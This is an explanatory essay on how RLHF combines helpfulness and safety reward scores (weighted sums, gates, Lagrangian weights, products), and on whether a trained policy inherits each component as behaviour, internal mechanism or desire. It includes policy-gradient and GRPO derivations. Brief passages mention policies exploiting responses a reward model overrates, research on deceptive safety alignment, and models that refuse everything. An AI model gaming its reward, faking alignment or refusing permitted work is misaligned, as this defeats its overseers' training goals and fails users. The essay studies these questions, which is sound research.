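# Whether a policy trained on a summed or gated reward can inherit the reward's components

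## How two scores become one training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, after its initial training on large amounts of text, so that people prefer its responses. Developers usually want the model to do what the user asks but decline to help with serious harm. Many of them train one scoring network for helpfulness and another for safety, merge the two scores into a single number, and train the model on that number. It is unclear whether the resulting model contains something that corresponds to each original score or only to the merged one.

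### From comparisons to an update

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic method into three steps: obtain a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against that reward model.

The preferences are comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. From many thousands of these choices developers train the reward model, which is typically a language model with a new final layer, so that it outputs one number for a prompt and response where it used to predict the next word. The usual training rule ties the gap between two scores to the chance that an annotator prefers one response to the other:

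P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses and r is the score. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of being preferred, and with a gap of 2, it has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Only gaps enter the formula, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

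The language model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses an action in a given situation. Here the situation is a prompt x and the action is a whole response y, so the policy, written π(y | x), is a probability distribution over responses given a prompt. In each round, the training program draws some prompts, samples responses from the policy and runs the reward model on each finished response.

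A raw score is a poor guide to what should change, because some prompts attract high scores whatever the response. The program therefore subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the score to expect, and what remains is the advantage: how much better the response scored than expected. One common baseline is the average over several responses to the same prompt. If four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 and the advantages are −0.3, −0.1, 0 and +0.4. (Some methods also divide by the spread of the group's scores.)

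Then comes the update. In its simplest form, the policy's parameters θ move in proportion to

A × ∇θ log π(y | x)

where A is the advantage and the second factor is the direction in which a small change of parameters makes response y more probable. A positive advantage moves the parameters that way and a negative one moves them back, by an amount that grows with its size. The text of the response determines the direction. The score contributes only the multiplier.

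Left to run without restraint, this loop tends to find responses that the reward model overrates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for the last ingredient, the KL penalty. The program keeps a frozen copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning, the reference policy π_ref, and charges the policy for departing from it. With the penalty included, training maximises the average, over prompts and over the policy's own responses, of

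r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If the policy gives a response twice as often as the reference policy does, the penalty for that response is about 0.69β. A response that has become rarer has a negative penalty, but the average penalty is never below zero. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started, which leaves it less room to increase the reward. Lambert reports that many recipes for training reasoning models, which reward answers that a program can check, now omit the penalty entirely.

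### Why developers train two reward models

This procedure requires only one reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes it as standard for developers either to train a single reward model for both helpfulness and safety or to combine the outputs of two.

The case for two scores starts from requests on which the criteria disagree. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, use the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other gives a complete, well-organized answer. TheLLM response that answers the question does more of what the user asked, but the refusal is safer. An annotator who can give only one verdict has to decide privately how much each criterion counts, and there is little reason to expect seventy annotators to decide the same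 way. Dai and colleagues ask annotators to rank the pair separately on each criterion, which leaves the weighting to the developer.

Two reward models with narrower tasks may also be easier to train than one. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) expected this because a single model would have to learn both which of two responses is better and how to tell an adversarial prompt from an innocent one. Collecting the data separately also let them write separate instructions for annotators, so that those working on safety could concentrate on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

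Training needs both scores. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* that a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but fails its users, while a model that tries to satisfy every request will satisfy the harmful ones too. The update above has room for only one multiplier, so the scores must be combined. Zhang and colleagues write the general solution as a function g that takes the scores of the separate reward models and returns a single reward, from which training subtracts the KL penalty as before. The scores that go into g are the reward components, and its output is the combined reward.

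### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose both reward models give scores between 0 and 1, and that on the serial-killer request the refusal gets 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety, while the full answer gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety.

**A fixed weighted sum.** The developer chooses a weight for each component before training and adds. With equal weights:

refusal: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55; full answer: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

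The refusal narrowly wins. If the developer had put 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety, the full answer would have won by 0.58 to 0.48. Liang, Zhong and colleagues note in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) that this summed reward is simple but sensitive to scale, because a reward model whose scores spread more widely has more influence than its weight suggests, and that developers have to retune the weights for each task.

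**A gate.** Here a condition decides which component counts, and the other drops out. Take the rule that a response with a safety score below 0.5 receives its safety score as reward, and any other response receives its helpfulness score:

refusal: safety is 0.9, so the reward is its helpfulness, 0.2; full answer: safety is 0.1, so the reward is 0.1

The refusal again gets the higher reward, but the rewards come from different scores. The full answer would get 0.1 whether its helpfulness was 0.9 or 0. Once the refusal is safe enough, extra safety doesn't raise its reward.

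A threshold like this compares one response's safety score with a fixed value, so the score's absolute level must be meaningful. Training on comparisons alone does not ensure that, but training on labels can. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model, trains its safety reward model on individual responses marked safe or unsafe. Its gate, however, depends on the prompt. Each general query belongs to either a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset, and only that dataset's reward applies. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise uses one reward design for harmful prompts and another for benign ones. If such a gate treated the serial-killer request as a safety prompt, the refusal would get 0.9 and the full answer 0.1, and helpfulness would not affect either reward. Llama 2's gate combines a test on the prompt with a threshold on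 the safety score.

**A sum whose weight moves during training.** In this form the developer sets a limit on harm and lets the training program find the weight. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states the goal that Safe RLHF introduced: make average helpfulness as high as possible while the average cost, a score for harmfulness, stays within a set limit. The program subtracts the cost multiplied by a weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. Taking the cost in the example as one minus the safety score, so 0.1 for the refusal and 0.9 for the full answer:

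at λ = 0.5, refusal: 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15; full answer: 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

at λ = 2, refusal: 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 = 0; full answer: 0.9 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.9

Early in a run, the program might give the full answer a higher reward than the refusal, and later a lower one, even though both reward models' scores for each response stay the same. The order flips at λ = 0.875. At any moment the reward is an ordinary weighted sum, and it differs from a fixed weighted sum only because the weights change during training.

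*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's safety training for GPT-5 multiplies the two scores instead. For the same pair, the product is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the refusal and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the full answer. Multiplying works somewhat like a gradual gate, because helpfulness counts for less as safety approaches zero.

### Whether anything in the policy corresponds to each score

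Under the equal-weight sum, the refusal's reward is 0.55 and the full answer's is 0.50. If these are the only two responses the program has sampled, the baseline is 0.525 and the advantages are +0.025 and −0.025. Those two multipliers are all that the update takes from the reward models, so it loses the fact that the responses differed by 0.7 on helpfulness and by 0.8 on safety, in opposite directions. Two bland answers to a cooking question, one scoring 0.55 on both components and the other 0.50 on both, would have produced the same multipliers.

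Methods combine the two scores at different points. Some add the rewards, while others, such as Safe RLHF, compute an advantage for each component and then combine the advantages. Liang and colleagues observe that in all the methods they survey, this happens before the policy update. The parameters receive a single update, with no record of how much of it came from helpfulness and how much from safety.

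So the policy never receives the two scores, only their combination. Can anything in it nevertheless correspond to each of them?

Whether a policy inherits the components of its reward affects how we should interpret its behaviour. For example, a question about how to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance could come from a fireworks technician or from someone planning to hurt people. A model might start to explain, break off, add warnings and end with general advice. It may have something like an aim of being useful and something like an aim of avoiding harm, with the hedged reply as a compromise between them. Or training may have produced a single learned response to requests of this type, made up of a partial explanation and some warnings, without any opposing tendency to say more.

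The reply reads the same whether the model has two conflicting aims or one learned response, but the two cases predict different behavior. If two aims conflict, weakening the one concerned with harm should produce the full explanation, and an unfamiliar situation that engages only one aim could change the reply without anyone intending it. If there is one learned response, training never created a separate tendency to give the full explanation, so a developer who looked for one inside the model would not find it.

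## What it would mean for a policy to inherit a component

The hedged reply has possible explanations besides two conflicting aims and one learned response. A policy's choices could follow the safety scores closely even if no part of the network dealt specifically with safety. Or some part could deal with safety without being anything like an aim. Each would be inheritance in some sense, and it is easy to mistake evidence for a weak sense for evidence for a strong one. From weakest to strongest, the four senses are behavioural, additive, mechanistic and motivational.

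### Choices that follow the scores

A policy shows behavioural inheritance of the safety component if its choices vary with the safety score while the helpfulness score stays the same. The reference policy may already have favoured safe answers, so what matters is how far training changed the choice. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x, the change is

D(y₁, y₂) = log [π(y₁ | x) / π(y₂ | x)] − log [π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)]

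Each logarithm gives the log-odds of y₁ against y₂, which are zero when the two are equally likely and rise as y₁ becomes more likely. Suppose y₁ and y₂ are answers to the fireworks question that both score 0.6 for helpfulness, but y₁ scores 0.9 for safety and y₂ scores 0.4. If the reference policy gives them equally often and the trained policy gives y₁ four times as often as y₂, D is log 4, or about 1.4.

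Positive values across many such pairs, also matched for length and style, are evidence of behavioural inheritance. An average near zero is evidence against it, but only for responses like those in the test. For example, a policy trained with a gate that removes safety from the reward above a threshold could follow safety scores among dangerous responses but not among harmless ones.

Additive inheritance also specifies how the scores combine. The change in log-odds must split into one term for each component:

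D(y₁, y₂) = [f_H(y₁) − f_H(y₂)] + [f_S(y₁) − f_S(y₂)]

Here f_H may depend on a response only through its helpfulness score, and f_S only through its safety score. (Without that restriction, every policy would satisfy the condition, because any number can be written as the sum of two others.) A given improvement in safety must therefore change the log-odds by the same amount whether or not the response is helpful. An experimenter can check this with four responses, one for each combination of high or low helpfulness and high or low safety.

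A policy whose log-odds followed the product of the two scores would fail the check. Raising a response's safety from 0.1 to 0.9 would add 0.72 to its log-odds against a fixed alternative if its helpfulness were 0.9, but only 0.16 if its helpfulness were 0.2. Both scores affect this policy's choices, so it has behavioural inheritance without additive inheritance.

Economists fit additive formulas to language models' choices. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, models played dictator games, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money. Most models favoured equal splits. The paper fits their choices with a formula equal to the player's own payoff minus a penalty for inequality. The fit gives each term a size, but it can't show that the model computes two terms, because a network that produced only the total would make the same choices. Similarly, if helpfulness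 and safety have equal weights, a response scoring 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other has the same total as a response scoring 0.5 on both, and a policy that computed only totals would satisfy the additive condition.

### Separate parts inside the policy

Mechanistic inheritance requires the policy to have a separate internal part for each reward component, so that an experimenter can change one without changing the other. A part could be a block of neurons or a direction in the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text. The best evidence would be that suppressing one part removes the effect of safety scores on the policy's choices but not the effect of helpfulness scores, and that suppressing another part does the reverse. If every intervention that weakens one effect weakens the other just as much, that is evidence against mechanistic inheritance.

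Merely shifting the balance between components is weaker evidence that a policy inherited them. *What Do LLMs Want?* reports that control vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations, reliably move models toward keeping more money. A vector could do this by weakening the inequality term or by strengthening the payoff term. To tell which, an experimenter needs choices where only inequality or only payoff is at stake.

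A component can be readable from a policy's activations even if the policy has not inherited it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe the usual method of reading activations, which is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from the activations alone. Their main example is a model that learned Othello from lists of moves. Probes recovered the state of each square with an error rate of 1.7%. They also require that such internal states cause the model's behaviour, and they cite separate evidence for that. A probe might recover a safety score that plays no part in choosing the policy's response.

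A lookup table can reproduce an agent's behaviour without sharing its mechanism. Suppose a table lists, for each prompt in some large set, every reply that a conflicted agent gave and how often. A program that draws replies from the table at those frequencies matches the agent's log-odds exactly, so if the agent's choices are additive, the program's are too. But no part of the table represents safety, so making the program less cautious would require rewriting the entries one by one.

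Trained networks are usually more than lookup tables. Every Othello game opens with one of four moves, and Goldstein and Levinstein report that when researchers left all games with one of those openings out of the training data, the model still played equally well in them. But a network can generalise from one merged quantity as well as from two separate ones, so generalisation doesn't show whether the components remain distinct.

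Mechanistic inheritance is the stronger sense because of what it requires of the network's internals, but it doesn't imply additive inheritance. A policy could contain one part for each component and a gate that determines which part counts.

The parts must also belong to the policy. A safety reward model may well contain a neat internal representation of harm, but it is a different network, so what researchers find there is evidence about the training signal rather than the policy. The same is true of a critic, a network that some training methods use to estimate the baseline and that developers normally don't deploy with the policy. This would change if the critic helped choose responses. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, points to the value network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which evaluates possible future positions during play and so affects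 which move the program makes.

### Trade-offs and conflicts

Motivational inheritance requires the policy to have a drive for each component. Each drive is toward what its component rewards, such as being useful or avoiding harm, and not necessarily toward a high score. Such a drive can be recognized by two features. It guides the policy in new situations, through whatever actions serve its aim there, and it still influences the policy when something else outweighs it.

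A thermostat can have separate parts without either mark. Suppose that its control rule sets the heating to

a × (target temperature − room temperature) − b × (price of electricity)

An engineer can unplug the price sensor and leave the rest working, so the two terms are mechanistically separate. But if someone opens a window, the device only heats harder, because it has no other way to keep the room warm, and the price term only lowers a number.

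The second mark is harder to define, because a consideration can affect a choice without pulling against it. A shopper who cares about price and quality might buy a better jacket for £80 instead of a plainer one for £50, and go home content. If the better jacket had cost £120, the shopper would have bought the plainer one. Price mattered, but a single preference for good value explains everything that happened. In a trade-off like this, two considerations enter one ranking, and the losing one has no further effect once the ranking is settled.

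When two considerations conflict, the losing one remains active. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house may keep the promise while still wanting to go swimming. Someone who hates swimming would make the same choice, but this person checks the weather, hurries with the boxes, and leaves at once if the friend cancels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) has a similar case, a person who gets up and makes breakfast while still longing for bed. The desire to stay in bed directs the person's thoughts and may be acting on whatever produces movement, even though it isn't in control.

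The counterpart of hurrying with the boxes in a language model might be declining a dangerous request but adding every piece of safe advice it can find, as if a drive to help were still active. However, training can teach that habit directly. The product reward that OpenAI reports using for GPT-5 favours a refusal with useful alternatives over a bare one. Better evidence would be a pull that shows up in a form training never rewarded. It counts against motivational inheritance if a drive disappears whenever the wording changes, or if the losing consideration affects nothing except the choice.

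Asking a model is not enough to establish whether it inherited a component of its reward. A model may know that its developers trained it for safety because it has read about its training or because they told it, but knowing this history doesn't mean it has safety as a goal. Similarly, a person can know that their parents tried to make them tidy without wanting to be tidy.

Effort is a more promising place to look. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or funding different policies. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94.4% of the others on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, in which the sponsor would fund a stated outcome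 if the model's entry won. Judges who couldn't see the outcomes compared entries written for outcomes in the top third of the model's ranking with entries written for outcomes in the bottom third. The entries for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models to try harder produced a win rate of 76.8%, so they had room to improve.

One exception bears on safety. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, and the model did not refuse, its entry won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no stated outcome. This looks a little like a drive against harm in a new form. It could also be a habit of complying half-heartedly with requests that resemble those the models had learned to refuse. In the comments on *Do LLMs have desires*, a forum post about the study, a reader objected that the models could probably tell the competition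 was fake. Someone replied that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the models' work.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion with five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They asked each model to rate its motivation to do a task from 0 to 100. Higher ratings correlated with better performance (0.33 to 0.41, depending on how they asked), and models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. But the tasks ranged from explaining code to counting to a billion, so a rating may only be a prediction of how well the model will do. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only what was at stake, which makes theirs the better test of whether a preference motivates. Their result shows that orderly choices are poor evidence of drives, though it doesn't prove that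 the models lack them.

### What theories of desire require

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, and their theories set different standards for motivational inheritance.

On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an objection to the simplest version: a person who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. The usual fix is to require a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring the thing about. By this standard, a language model's tendency to produce stock refusals is like the stutter and isn't enough for a desire to avoid harm. A model with that desire would also have to warn, ask questions or stay silent when it represented doing so as the way to prevent harm. On this version of the theory, the contented shopper still has both a desire to save money and a desire for quality,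 because having both requires only two dispositions, which need not conflict.

Warren Quinn's Radioman is a case against such theories. Radioman turns on every radio he finds, but gets no pleasure from it and sees no reason to do it. If he has no desire to turn on radios, being disposed to do something is not sufficient for desiring to do it.

Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, attribute desires based on a system's whole pattern of behaviour. If the behaviour is sufficiently complex and best explained by beliefs and desires, the system has them, and its desires are the goals that its actions promote. The thermostat is too simple to qualify. The lookup table is harder to exclude, because its inner states are not directly relevant on this view. A table large enough to cover every situation would have the conflicted agent's desires. Functionalists avoid this result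 by requiring an internal state that plays enough of the causal roles of a desire, which brings the motivational sense closer to the mechanistic one.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that a wide range of these theories allow language agents to have beliefs and desires. A language agent is a language model with added software that stores memories and goals, usually as English text, and feeds them back into the prompt. But the policy did not inherit these goals from its reward, because they come from the prompt. Butlin doubts that these goals are desires. According to the summary of the objection in the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, desires must enter into practical reasoning and must come from a process that tends to make them coherent, whereas designers just write down the agents' goals.

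Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire comes closest to the subject of reward components because it ties desire to learning. It holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, explains the version that Schroeder developed with Nomy Arpaly. The brain compares the reward it receives with the reward it expected, and the difference makes the behaviour that led to it more or less likely in future. For example, Juan, a beginner, takes a correct dance step and his partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, the smile, or the approval behind it, was a reward for him and therefore something he desired. He has a lasting desire for such approval if his brain is organised so that whenever he represents it, the representation contributes to the signal.

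RLHF has a similar loop, but the reward model, rather than the policy, represents the response as safe or helpful and produces the signal. Computing the reward outside the policy doesn't by itself prevent it from constituting the policy's desires. If Juan's reward system sat in a box beside him and communicated by radio, it would be strange to conclude that he wanted nothing. The difference is that Juan's reward system stays with him, whereas developers normally deploy a policy without its reward models. The deployed policy's parameters are fixed, so its representations can't drive reward-based learning. On Schroeder's theory, then, the larger system of policy, reward models and update program might have had desires during training, but the deployed policy on its own has none.

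Butlin points out that even during training, the reward in the standard setup changes the weights only after the network has processed an input, so it does not affect how the network processed that input. The exception is a model that receives earlier rewards as part of its input and can adjust its next actions in response.

Pober would place desire elsewhere in the same system, in the reward an organism expects. Marge expects to hate frog legs, but tries them out of politeness and loves them. If her desires lay in what the system treats as a reward when she receives it, she would have wanted frog legs all along. In RLHF, the obvious counterpart of expected reward is the critic's estimate, but the critic is also usually not deployed with the policy. The policy would have desires in this sense only if it had learned to predict for itself how good a response would be and chose responses by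 that prediction. For each component to survive as a desire, the policy would presumably need separate predictions of helpfulness and safety.

Alternatively, reward may produce desires without constituting them. The forum post *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* imagines an agent whose desires a simple-minded demon edits from outside. If the agent has 10 points of desire for something and the reward is −5, the demon adjusts the desires to reduce the gap. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, holds that reward signals give living creatures evidence about what is valuable, much as signals from the retina give them evidence about distance, and that the creatures pursue the value rather than the signal. On either account, a reward outside the policy could leave it with drives that keep operating after training. This seems the more natural way to understand motivational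 inheritance. Schroeder's theory would rule out such inheritance in every deployed policy with fixed parameters, even one that found new ways to prevent harm and persisted under pressure. A policy that behaved this way would be a reason to doubt the theory.

### Goldstein and Levinstein on desires in language models

Goldstein and Levinstein find quite strong evidence that language models represent the world internally. They are much less sure that the models have desires, which also require stable dispositions to act. As evidence for desires, they cite bargaining games in which earlier experience of the other role changed how GPT-3 and GPT-4 played, and coding agents that make a plan, test their work and revise it when it fails. As evidence against, they note that the user usually sets the agent's goal, that each session starts without memory of the last, and that pretraining, fine-tuning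 and prompts all shape behaviour at once. They suggest that the result may be a "patchwork of competing dispositional sources" rather than a coherent set of desires.

The objection they take most seriously is that a small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the behaviour as different ways of pursuing one goal. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) partly supports this objection. In one of its experiments, models' responses were generally inconsistent across altered versions of the test, though not random.

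Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies. The first is that each session creates a separate agent with its own desires, so the agent in a chess session wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry. The second is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour. Both replies may succeed in defending desires in general, but neither gives much support to the claim that a policy inherits components of its reward. If desires last only as long as a session, a component has left a lasting drive only if the same drive recurs across sessions. And if the one stable goal is to please the user, helpfulness and safety are two ways of pleasing the user rather than separate drives.

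For an interpretationist, a patchwork of competing dispositions weakens the case for desires, because the dispositions don't add up to a coherent goal. But a patchwork is what one would expect if a policy had inherited its components separately, and shard theory, a proposal about how reward training forms values, starts from a similar picture. The main question is whether each disposition is broad enough to count as a drive or is only a reaction to certain prompts.

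Goldstein and Levinstein reach no verdict, but they think the question will be easier to answer for philosophers who hold that desires are internal representations with the right causal role. Researchers can inspect everything that happens inside a language model, which they can't do with a person. For the safety component, researchers would have to find an internal state that represents harm and show that it steers the policy away from harm across many different prompts, including some where the policy helps anyway.

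## The argument that a single number erases its parts

If researchers look inside a policy for something that the safety score put there, a simple argument says that they will find nothing:

1. The reward models change the policy only through the advantage.
2. The advantage depends only on combined scores.
3. So two pairs of component scores with the same combination produce the same update.
4. Therefore nothing about the separate components can reach the policy.

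Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that single-number rewards can't account for some aspects of biological and artificial intelligence, and they favour explicitly multi-objective models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) address the erasure of components more directly in *GD²PO*, pointing out that when a response does well on one component and badly on another, adding the two advantages can make it indistinguishable from a response on which the components agree.

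For a single response, every step of the argument before its conclusion is correct. The two bland cooking answers had very different component scores from the serial-killer pair but received the same multipliers.

The conclusion still doesn't follow, because a policy learns from many thousands of responses, and the text of each response sets the direction of the resulting update. Safety scores rise with some features of the text and helpfulness scores with others, so each component can leave its own pattern across many updates even though no single update identifies it.

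### The update for a sum is a sum of updates

The policy gradient makes this precise. For one prompt x, the policy's average reward is

J = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y), summed over all responses y

Only π depends on the parameters θ, so the gradient of J is the sum of r(x, y) ∇π(y | x). Since ∇π = π ∇log π, this equals the average of r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) over the policy's own responses, which a training program can estimate by sampling. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) goes through these steps and also shows that subtracting a baseline, the same number for every reward, leaves the average update unchanged. This is because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π is zero.

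Now let the reward be a weighted sum, r = w_H r_H + w_S r_S. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

E[r ∇log π] = w_H E[r_H ∇log π] + w_S E[r_S ∇log π]

The average update for the summed reward is therefore the weighted sum of the updates that the helpfulness and safety models would have produced separately, starting from the same policy. (The KL penalty adds a separate term that doesn't depend on how the reward is divided.) If the baseline is the group's average score, the equality holds exactly for every batch, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. In the serial-killer example, helpfulness contributed −0.175 to the refusal's advantage of +0.025, and safety contributed +0.2.

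A policy with two parameters shows how the components of a summed reward can become separate again. Suppose the policy independently chooses whether to give clear steps and whether to add a warning in each answer. One parameter sets the log-odds of steps and the other sets the log-odds of a warning. Both start at zero, so the four possible answers are equally likely. An answer scores 1 for helpfulness if it has steps and 1 for safety if it has a warning, and the reward is the total.

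| Answer | Total | Advantage | Direction for the steps parameter | Direction for the warning parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps and warning | 2 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Steps only | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Warning only | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Multiplying each answer's advantage by its directions and averaging over the four answers gives an update of +0.25 to each parameter. Training on helpfulness alone would change the steps parameter by +0.25 and leave the warning parameter unchanged, while training on safety alone would change only the warning parameter, also by +0.25. So each parameter gets the same update from the total as from its own component, even though the steps-only and warning-only answers have the same total and the same advantage.

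This policy had a separate parameter for each feature. A real network might adjust both features through the same parameters, and then the same reward could strengthen one merged tendency. The calculation shows that components can shape a policy separately, but it doesn't establish that they do.

*Reward is not the optimization target*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes reward as something that strengthens computations inside a network. For example, rewarding an agent for picking up trash might strengthen the routines it uses to recognise trash, look for it and put it away. On this view, if the policy already computes something about harm when it writes a careful answer, a high total can strengthen that computation even if the reward contains no description of safety.

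### Labels and cancellations

A sum does lose the components' labels. Suppose a developer replaced the helpfulness and safety models with a single network that output the same totals, or with a "style" model and a "content" model whose scores added up to those totals. Every update would be the same, and so would the finished policy. So nothing in the policy can depend on how the developer divided the total. If the policy ends up with a separate representation of harm, that representation must come from the pattern of totals, the texts and what the network had already learned.

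Summing the rewards also loses any effects that cancel. If the small policy had a third choice, whether to include technical detail, and detail raised helpfulness by 0.3 and lowered safety by 0.3, then with equal weights the two contributions to the detail parameter would cancel and leave it unchanged. A policy whose reward ignored detail would have the same parameter value. When the contributions don't cancel exactly, only their difference affects the parameter.

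The components disagree often enough for this to matter. Liu, Liu and colleagues measured the share of responses with a positive advantage on one component and a negative one on another. Some of their models that learned to call software tools soon produced few such responses, but when they trained on usefulness and harmlessness, the disagreement persisted throughout the run. However, opposite signs don't necessarily erase the whole contribution. Two responses with mixed advantages can still push a parameter the same way, or cancel on one parameter and reinforce each other on another.

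Additivity also holds only for one update at a time. Each update changes which responses the policy produces, and that change depends on both components. Training on a sum therefore differs from training one policy on helpfulness and another on safety and then adding the changes. An additive update does not guarantee additive inheritance, which concerns the finished policy's log-odds and requires a separate calculation of the best policy.

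### Dividing by the spread of the scores

Many recent training programs subtract the group's average score and then rescale the result. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so every group with any variation produces advantages of a similar size. When the scores are totals, each component's contribution to the advantage therefore depends on how the other components vary within the group.

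For the serial-killer request, the two totals, 0.55 and 0.50, have a standard deviation of about 0.035, and dividing by it turns the advantages of ±0.025 into ±0.7071. Safety's contribution to the refusal's advantage grows from 0.2 to 5.66, and helpfulness's from −0.175 to −4.95. If both responses had scored 0.5 for helpfulness, with the same safety scores, the totals would have been 0.70 and 0.30, and safety would have contributed only 0.71. Changing only the helpfulness scores therefore changes safety's effect on the update eightfold.

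The effect is largest when the components disagree. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains that scores moving in opposite directions can bring the standard deviation of their total close to zero, and dividing by it turns noise into large advantages. In the serial-killer pair, for example, if the safety model had scored the full answer 0.22 instead of 0.1, that answer's total would have been 0.56, and an update of the same size would have favoured it over the refusal. This is worrying because people might use the method on requests where helpfulness and safety conflict.

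Dividing a whole group by one positive number can't change the direction of that group's update, but averaging over groups with different divisors can make the overall direction wrong. *GradAlign* (2026) proves that with pass-or-fail rewards, the average direction for a prompt is still correct. For other rewards, it gives a counterexample with three equally likely responses that earn 0, 1 and 3. The true gradient changes their log-odds parameters in the ratio −4 : −1 : 5. If the program samples two responses at a time and divides by the spread, only the sign of each difference remains, and the ratio becomes −1 : 0 : 1. The proof doesn't cover a total of two pass-or-fail scores, because that total can be 0, 1 or 2.

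Even with one pass-or-fail reward, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes what training maximises. If p is the chance of success on a prompt, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) finds that with large groups GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p rather than p. Its slope is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01, so a small improvement counts for five times as much on the harder prompt. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) reaches a similar result for finite groups, where the objective still always rises with p but on a different scale. Because the scale is curved, rescaling a total is not the same as rescaling each component and adding.

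These distortions can show up in a model's behaviour. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models trained with GRPO to predict the probabilities of uncertain outcomes were extremely overconfident. Models trained the same way but without the division were well calibrated.

### Clipping the components together or apart

Training programs often take several steps on one batch of responses, and they limit how far those steps can go. Let ρ be the probability of a response, or more often of one token in it, under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. Each response contributes

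min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A]

to the objective, where clip replaces any ratio outside the interval by the nearest endpoint. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) spells out the effect on the gradient. A response with a positive reward contributes nothing once its ratio exceeds the upper limit, and a response with a negative reward contributes nothing once its ratio falls below the lower one. The gradient of the KL penalty doesn't change.

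At the first step on a new batch, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. At later steps, it matters whether the program adds the components before or after clipping. Suppose a response has an advantage of +1 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, and ε is 0.2.

If the program adds first, the total advantage is 0 and the response contributes nothing, whatever its ratio. If it clips each component separately and then adds, the result depends on the ratio:

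- At ρ = 1, the contributions are +1 and −1, which cancel. The same happens anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2.
- At ρ = 1.3, helpfulness contributes 1.2, which no longer changes with ρ, and safety contributes −1.3. The total is −0.1, and the gradient makes the response less likely.
- At ρ = 0.7, helpfulness contributes 0.7 and safety contributes −0.8, which no longer changes with ρ. The total is again −0.1, but the gradient makes the response more likely.

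The ratio can leave the interval even though this response's own contributions cancel, because updates for other responses change the same parameters. With separate clipping, the disagreement then moves the ratio back towards the interval, whereas with joint clipping it has no effect.

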